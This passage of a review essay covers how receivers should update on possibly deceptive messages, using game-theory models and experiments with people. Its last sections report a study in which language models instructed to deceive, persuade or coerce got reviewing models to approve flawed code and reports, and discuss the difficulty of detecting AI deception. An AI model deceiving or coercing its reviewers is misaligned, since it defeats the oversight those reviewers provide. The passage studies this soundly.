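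They also found that deceivers sometimes benefit when the receiver has a more accurate detector. They applied their model to "honeypots", decoy computers that reveal intruders because no legitimate user touches them. Suppose 70 of 100 computers are real and 30 are decoys. An attacker with a poor detector attacks all 100. With the balanced detector in the table, the attacker correctly identifies 80 percent of each kind, so it mistakes 14 real computers for decoys and spares them, and it attacks 6 decoys. If the defender values sparing a real computer at 2 and luring an attacker to a decoy at 1, the defender's total rises from 30 to 34. The attacker also gains, making 80 correct choices instead of 70.

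A receiver needs a definition of a lie to detect one, and models define lies differently. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) describes one persuasion model in which a lie is a departure from the reporting rule the sender promised to follow, and another in which a lie is any message that does not match the true state. If a prosecutor follows his announced rule and the result is "guilty" for an innocent defendant, that result is a lie only under the second definition.

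Checking can also change what the sender discloses. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) finds that lowering the cost of checking can leave the receiver less informed and worse off, even with only two states and two actions. A receiver who weighs the cost of checking against its benefit while treating the message as fixed will miss this effect.

### Receivers who misprocess information

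The averaging property requires the receiver to apply Bayes' rule as well as to know the reporting rule. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, study a receiver who understands the sender's strategy but prefers pleasant beliefs. This receiver weighs the pleasure of expecting a good outcome against a psychological cost of departing from the Bayesian posterior. The resulting belief is

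wishful belief in state *s* ∝ Bayesian posterior of *s* × exp(ρ × payoff in *s*)

The payoff is what the receiver would get in that state from the action they plan to take, and ρ measures how wishful their thinking is. If ρ is 0, the belief is Bayesian.

In thousands of pounds, a sound car is worth 1 to the buyer and a faulty one −2. At ρ = 0.1, the Bayesian posterior needed for a sale falls from 0.67 to 0.63, so a seller who can commit to a test could sell 95 percent of the cars instead of 90 percent. At ρ = 0.2, the buyer raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.73 and buys without hearing anything from the seller. An average belief above the prior therefore does not prove that someone has deceived the receiver.

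Wishful thinking makes persuasion harder when the sender recommends caution. In one of Augias and Barreto's applications, a health agency promotes a preventive treatment by informing people about the risk of infection, which is either low or high. In their illustration, a Bayesian accepts the treatment once the probability of high risk reaches 0.27, while a wishful person with ρ = 2 accepts it only once that probability reaches 0.69. If the probability starts at 0.2, the best information policy persuades 75 percent of Bayesians but only 29 percent of these wishful people.

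When a receiver chooses between two actions, wishful thinking favours the one with both the highest possible payoff and the larger difference between its good and bad outcomes. Buying the car and refusing the treatment are both such actions. Augias and Barreto conclude that a broker selling a risky investment always does better with a wishful client. The result assumes that the sender knows how wishful the receiver is.

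Other mistakes can help the receiver. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024) describes a company that cares only about whether a project is profitable and a consultant who cares only about whether it is sustainable. The company knows that the project is profitable with probability 0.4 and sustainable with probability 0.65, but wrongly treats the two as independent, so it puts the probability that the project is both at 0.26 instead of the true 0.3. Because of this mistake, the consultant has to make her advice more informative about profit to persuade the company to continue. The company then makes the right decision 64 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it had known that the two were correlated.

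The same mistake harms the company if the true probability that a project is both profitable and sustainable is 0.2 and the separate probabilities stay the same. The company now overestimates how often its interests match the consultant's. The consultant's best policy is to recommend all such projects and two thirds of those that are sustainable but unprofitable. The company follows her advice and is right only 50 percent of the time, but it would have been right 60 percent of the time if it had ignored her. Senkov and Kerman prove that the mistake helps the receiver exactly when it makes the receiver underestimate the probability of states in which the two sides' interests match.

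### The cost of distrust

Distrust protects a receiver from false reports but also weakens the effect of true ones. Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, measured both effects in simulated communities of 64 agents. The agents had to find out whether a new option, B, was better than an old one, A, which succeeds half the time. B's true success rate was 50.1 percent. Agents who thought B was probably better kept testing it and reported their results to everyone else.

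Some agents were unreliable. Misinformants reported random results, and disinformants reversed theirs. The reliable agents knew what share of the community was reliable but not who was. "Gullible" agents accepted every report in full, while "aligned" agents discounted all reports according to the share of reliable agents. Ball and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination. The table gives the share of communities that agreed on B, out of those that reached agreement, and the median number of steps they took to do so.

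| Unreliable agents | Share reliable | Correct, gullible | Correct, aligned | Steps, gullible | Steps, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 321 | 321 |
| Misinformants | 75% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 399 | 450 |
| Misinformants | 50% | 86.2% | 97.7% | 597 | 610 |
| Misinformants | 25% | 70.0% | 96.9% | 847 | 1,315 |
| Disinformants | 75% | 87.2% | 97.6% | 610 | 415 |
| Disinformants | 50% | 39.8% | 98.4% | 1,118 | 633 |
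| Disinformants | 25% | 1.8% | 93.8% | 459 | 1,238 |

Discounting kept communities accurate in almost every condition. Ball and colleagues conclude that it also slowed them, except when half of the agents were disinformants. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Aligned communities were also faster when a quarter of the agents were disinformants, and the figure for gullible communities in the bottom row is based on only nine that reached the truth. The slowdown is clearest with misinformants, especially when they made up three quarters of the community. In that condition, 43 of the 500 aligned communities had not agreed on anything after 20,000 steps, compared with two of the gullible ones.

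Neither kind of agent tries to learn which colleagues are reliable, unlike a receiver who updates on the claim and the source together. A uniform discount reduces the influence of honest agents as much as dishonest ones, and it protects little against a few liars in influential positions. Ball and colleagues also simulated gullible agents on a network of 1,005 people, based on email records from a European research institution. When the ten people with the most outgoing connections became disinformants, the median time for average confidence in B to reach 0.7 rose from 1,250 steps to 2,000. Making a random quarter of the network misinformants had the same effect, though the comparison rests on only ten runs per condition. Aligned agents would have had almost no defence against the ten disinformants, because with more than 99 percent of the network reliable, they would have discounted each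 report by less than 1 percent.

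## How people and language models respond to possibly false messages

### Judging a source by what it says

Under Bayes' rule, a receiver should give a claim less weight when its source is doubtful, and should lose trust in a source that says something implausible. Collins and colleagues looked for both effects in five online experiments. In some, participants rated a claim's convincingness from 0 to 10, learned who had made it, and rated it again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. In the other experiments, participants rated the speaker's reliability before and after reading the claim.

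| What changed | First study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Rating of the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Rating of the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Rating of the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

In the first study, 99 participants rated claims and 131 rated sources; the replication had 79 for each. The last figure in the table has a 95 percent interval from −0.64 to 0.22, so it is unclear from the replication whether unexpected claims reduce trust.

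Bayes' rule roughly accounts for the weaker effect in the replication, because the unexpected claims there were less implausible. Participants initially rated how convincing these claims were at 4.3 on average, compared with 3.0 in the first study. If these ratings correspond to probabilities of 0.43 and 0.30, trust starts at 0.5, and an unreliable source guesses at random, then trust should fall by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale in the replication and 1.3 points in the first study. The ratings are only a rough substitute for probabilities, but the predicted falls are close to the observed ones.

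The finding that unreliable sources made claims *less* convincing is harder to explain. Collins and colleagues take it as evidence that people sometimes treat a source as "anti-reliable", so that its assertion of a claim makes the claim less probable. A drug addict would be anti-reliable about valium only if he recommended it more often when it did not work, and it is hard to see why he would. But participants gave their first rating before they knew who was speaking, and may have imagined an ordinary speaker. If a claim has a prior of 0.3 and an ordinary speaker's assertion has a likelihood ratio of 2, the first rating would reflect a probability of 0.46. Learning that the speaker is uninformative would return the probability to 0.3, even if participants did not treat the speaker as anti-reliable.

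In the last experiment, the 416 participants were told nothing about the speaker's reliability. Two groups read that the speaker had made a claim to someone else, which was expected for one group and unexpected for the other. They then rated a second claim by the same speaker on another subject. The group that had read the expected claim rated the second claim 0.64 points higher than the group that had read the unexpected one. A third group, which read only the second claim, rated it 0.09 points lower than the first group did and 0.56 points higher than the second group did. Collins and colleagues treat neither comparison with the third group as conclusive. If the pattern is real, a speaker loses more credibility by making one unexpected claim than they gain by making one expected claim.

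### Two inspectors who may be lying

Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, gave 180 people in the UK a problem with all the probabilities supplied. The police want to know whether a suspect is a hitman for the mob, and the prior probability that the suspect is one is 0.1. Two inspectors report separately, and an honest inspector is right 95 percent of the time. The probability that both inspectors work for the mob is also 0.1, and if they do, they know the truth and always lie. The correct probabilities below follow from these figures.

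| What the inspectors report | Correct probability that they are deceivers | Participants' average estimate | Share who chose the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say he is not the hitman | 0.01 | Rose, but should have fallen | 10% |
| Both say he is the hitman | 0.52 | Rose too little | 28% |
| They disagree | 0 | 0.25 | 31% |

Participants could answer that the probability of deception had risen, fallen or stayed the same, so a random guess would have been right a third of the time.

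The suspect is innocent in 900 of 1,000 such cases. Two honest inspectors would both clear the suspect in about 731 cases, but two lying inspectors would do so in only 10, because they clear only the guilty. Two reports that the suspect is innocent are therefore strong evidence of honesty. Two honest inspectors would both accuse the suspect in about 83 cases and two lying inspectors in 90, so after two accusations the participant should think deception slightly more likely than honesty.

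Pilditch and colleagues attribute the errors to base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. A participant who ignored the low prior and thought guilt and innocence equally likely would put the probability of deception at 0.11 after either pair of matching reports. That is too high when the inspectors clear the suspect and far too low when they accuse him, and participants made both errors. A model of a receiver who neglects base rates has to give the prior less weight than Bayes' rule does.

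Base-rate neglect does not explain participants' errors when the inspectors disagree. Two inspectors who know the truth and always lie cannot contradict each other, so disagreement rules out deception whatever its prior probability. Participants may have thought, contrary to the instructions, that one inspector could be corrupt without the other. Disagreement would then be a reason for suspicion, and their mistake would be assuming the wrong reporting rule.

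Participants then heard from a forensic expert and an eyewitness, who either both supported or both contradicted the claim that the suspect was the hitman. Where the inspectors had agreed, between 56 and 77 percent of participants now correctly judged which way the probability of deception had changed, but most of their numerical estimates were still wrong. It is easier to see whether an outside report agrees with the inspectors than to work out how often honest inspectors would clear a suspect. A deceiver who is the receiver's only source benefits from the difficulty of the second task, even if the receiver already suspects deception.

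### Why a retracted claim can keep its influence

People sometimes go on believing a claim after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2025) reviews two main explanations. A correction may remove part of a story without offering another explanation, or people may trust the source of the claim more than the source of the correction.

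Only the second follows directly from Bayes' rule. Suppose a mechanic tells the car buyer that the gearbox is failing, and the buyer thinks the mechanic is four times as likely to say this if the car is faulty. The probability that the car is sound falls from 0.6 to 0.27. The seller then denies the fault, and the buyer thinks a denial is twice as likely if the car is sound. The probability rises only to 0.43, so the mechanic's claim continues to influence the buyer, as it should. Sanna and colleagues cite an earlier study by two of them in which the effect appeared when the corrector seemed less reliable than the original source, but not when the corrector seemed more reliable.

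In a 2025 experiment, Sanna and colleagues had 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read about a fictional politician. One prosecutor accuses him of taking a bribe, and another later says he did not take one. Participants rated the probability of the bribe from 0 to 100 at each stage. They also estimated how likely a reliable or an unreliable prosecutor would be to report a bribe if it had happened and if it had not. From these answers, Sanna and colleagues built a belief network for each participant and calculated what that person should have concluded.

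The accusation raised belief in the bribe by 7 to 9 points on average. After the denial, belief returned to within 3 points of where it had started, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. The result was similar whether the politician belonged to the participant's own party, the other party or no stated party. The experiment found no continued influence from the accusation. It was a mild test, because the two sources held the same office, and under Bayes' rule a denial as strong as the accusation cancels it.

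Participants changed their beliefs less after the accusation than their own answers implied. A model can represent this caution by raising the likelihood ratio to a power below 1. With a power of one half, a ratio of 10 acts like a ratio of 3.2, and the car buyer's belief rises from 0.6 to 0.83 instead of 0.94. But participants may also have doubted the probabilities they had just given, which would make them distrustful rather than biased. Noor and Yang's test could distinguish bias from distrust, but it requires messages that differ in rarity and have the same likelihood ratio. After the denial, participants' beliefs did not differ significantly from the predictions. The correlation between predicted and actual beliefs was 0.51, so the networks accounted for about a quarter of the variation between people.

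Participants also rated the accuser less reliable than prosecutors in general. The drop was about 18 points when the politician belonged to their own party or had no stated party, and 10 points when he belonged to the other party. Participants were therefore unusually lenient toward an accuser of the other party, and party loyalty did not make them unusually harsh toward an accuser of their own. They already thought a politician from the other party more likely to have taken a bribe, so the accusation surprised them less and, under Bayes' rule, should have reduced their trust in the accuser less.

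### Correcting for what the sender wants

In these studies, participants had to judge whether a source was lying. In a game from *Inferring truth from lies* (Oey and Vul, 2022), participants knew which way the sender wanted to mislead them and had to estimate how far. The sender draws 100 red and blue marbles, can change the colour of any marble by clicking on it, and then shows them to a judge, who guesses how many were originally red. In one version, each change takes one click. In the other, the first change takes one click, the second two, and so on, so changing seven marbles takes 28 clicks instead of seven.

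Oey and Vul analysed the choices of 131 students, who alternated between the roles of sender and judge. On average, judges guessed 7.0 marbles below the reported number when senders wanted them to guess too high, and 5.8 above it when senders wanted them to guess too low. Judges also corrected by about four marbles more when senders lost little by lying.

The judges could not have learned this difference from experience, because they played against a computer whose lies averaged five marbles however much effort the clicking took, and they received no feedback on individual rounds. They must have inferred that a sender who can lie with little effort will lie more, as a receiver does in Gmytrasiewicz's model by imagining itself in the sender's place. Students who told larger lies as senders also tended to make larger corrections as judges. Judging a sender by oneself is accurate only to the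 extent that the two are alike, and here the judges corrected slightly too much on average.

Sheremeta and Shields found less consistency between the two roles. In their experiment, participants acted as both sender and receiver in a game played only once, and they tended to deceive as senders and trust as receivers. They were also offered gambles equivalent to the receiver's choice if the message carried no information. Comparing their choices in the game and the gambles showed that receivers took information from the message, so a taste for risk could not fully explain their trust. If these receivers had judged senders by their own conduct, they should have been warier. The results may differ from those of the marble game because its players are told the sender's aim and switch roles for 100 rounds.

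### Truthful messages before a lie

*How to Lie If You Must* (2025) presents a computational model of senders who build trust before they lie, and tests it with data from an online experiment. In the model, a deception succeeds only if the receiver trusts the sender enough to accept the false signal, but attempting to deceive the receiver can easily damage that trust.

A simple calculation, separate from the study's model, shows why. Suppose a sender sends ten messages, and the receiver accepts each with a probability equal to the share that are true. If two are true, the sender tells eight lies, but the receiver accepts only a fifth of them, so 1.6 succeed on average. If eight are true, the receiver accepts four fifths of the two lies, which is also 1.6. The sender deceives most often by lying half the time, when 2.5 lies succeed on average.

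This receiver could do better with a different rule if it knew what share of messages were lies. If it gains as much by accepting a true message as it loses by accepting a false one, a Bayesian receiver should accept every message when more than half are true and none when fewer are. A sender could then lie slightly less than half the time and have every lie accepted. Accepting only some messages protects the receiver against this sender, but it also means rejecting many true messages.

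If one message matters much more than the others, the sender has a reason to save the lie for it. *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) studies this with a game of 20 periods, one of which carries more weight. In each period, the sender reports on the state of the world, and the receiver acts on what they believe and then learns whether the report was a lie. The sender is either a computer that always tells the truth or a human who gains when the receiver chooses wrongly, so one lie identifies the sender as human.

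Human senders often told the truth until the important period and then lied. They did this much more often than the standard equilibrium predicts. The tactic works on receivers who, like the car buyer after five small truths, do not consider that a liar might tell the truth at first to gain their trust. The senders' behaviour does not show that receivers reasoned this way, because senders may have misjudged how trusting receivers were.

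### Language models as receivers

Language models now review requests from other models, and those requests may contain false claims. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how far one model could change another's decision. In three of their settings, a model asked a reviewing model to approve a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report. Each request contained grounds for rejection. In some runs, the researchers instructed the requesting model to use deception, persuasion without false claims, or coercion, and compared the approval rates with those of runs without such an instruction.

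| Instruction to the requesting model | Rise in approval, all runs | Rise in approval, runs in which it tried the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31 points | 36 points |
| Persuade | 19 points | 18 points |
| Coerce | 6 points | 15 points |

These averages cover all pairs of models in the three settings. The researchers decided which runs received an instruction, so the first column estimates the effect of giving it. The second column includes only runs in which the model tried the tactic and broke none of the other rules. The model may have been more willing to lie when the reviewer already seemed ready to approve, so this column shows an association but cannot prove that the lies caused the approvals.

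Even the first column combines the effect of the messages with the effect of extra attempts. A run without an instruction ended with the reviewer's first decision, but in the other runs the requesting model could try again after a rejection, sending up to four messages. If a reviewer approved each attempt independently with a 10 percent chance, four attempts would raise the approval rate to 34 percent, a 24-point increase without any influence from the messages. Real reviewers probably repeat their earlier decisions more often, but extra attempts could explain the whole six-point rise for coercion. Deception and persuasion both had the extra attempts, so the 12-point difference between them is better evidence that false claims themselves increase approvals.

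Approval rates do not show whether the reviewers updated correctly. If a reviewer approves code only at a probability of 0.7 or higher, a message could raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.65 and the reviewer would still reject the code. A high approval rate after false claims could also be reasonable if most requesting models are honest and the reviewer cannot check the claims. To test for Bayesian updating, researchers would have to ask for probabilities before and after each message and vary the reliability of the source while keeping the words the same. The hitman problem would suit this purpose because its correct answers differ sharply from those of a receiver who neglects the base rate.

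### Measuring what a language model believes

Such a test would record what a model states, which may differ from what it believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind consider models that may be deceiving others. They argue that finding out what such a model believed, and so whether it lied, is difficult at best, and that for current models the question may have no definite answer. The same difficulty arises when the model is the receiver. It also affects Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of belief misalignment, which relied on language models to estimate a partner's beliefs.

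The context can change the belief an observer is trying to measure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda report that a prompt sometimes seems to alter what a model believes, so a model that contradicts an earlier statement may be honest both times. Suppose a model puts the probability that a car is sound at 0.6 in one conversation and at 0.75 in another, which describes the same car in different words and includes a message from the seller. An observer can't tell how much of the difference the message caused. A fairer comparison would repeat the second conversation with the message replaced by a neutral sentence of similar length and style.

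Models also readily play roles. When researchers ask a model to act as a trusting buyer, it may give the probability that such a buyer would give, without relying on that figure for anything else. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda similarly caution that a model may only be following instructions when it deceives in a fictional scenario that encourages deception.

A habit can also look like a change of belief. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the likelier explanation. They recommend similar experiments on models, changing the situation slightly and checking whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model held the belief. A reviewing model that approves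 code after any confident paragraph, even one about a different program, has not come to believe that the code is safe.

A model's stated reasons also don't establish whether a message influenced its decision. In the study by Smith, Guo and colleagues, reviewers that approved a request after a threat never gave the threat as their reason. Either the threats influenced the reviewers and they didn't report it, or the threats had no effect and the small rise in approval came from the extra attempts.

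Researchers can check whether a language model's actions match its stated probability. In the earlier example, an inspection costs £100 and prevents a loss of £2,000 if the car is faulty, so it is worth buying only if the probability that the car is sound is below 0.95. If a model's stated probability is 0.99 and it still buys the inspection, it may be acting on a lower probability, but it may also be risk-averse or have learned that careful buyers order inspections. Varying the price would help test this, because a model that acts on a stated probability of 0.99 and is not risk-averse should stop buying the inspection once it costs more than £20.

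Researchers can test whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent without settling what the model believes. If the model's probability that a car is sound rises from 0.6 to 0.94 when the seller calls it sound, the message has multiplied the odds by about 10. A model that has read about the flood and starts at 0.05 should then move to about 0.34, provided that the flood doesn't change how it expects sellers to behave. If it moves to 0.94 instead, it is adopting a fixed probability regardless of its prior, as the maximum-entropy receiver does. Telling the model that this seller has often lied about faulty cars should reduce the multiplier, and telling it that the seller calls every car sound should reduce it to 1.
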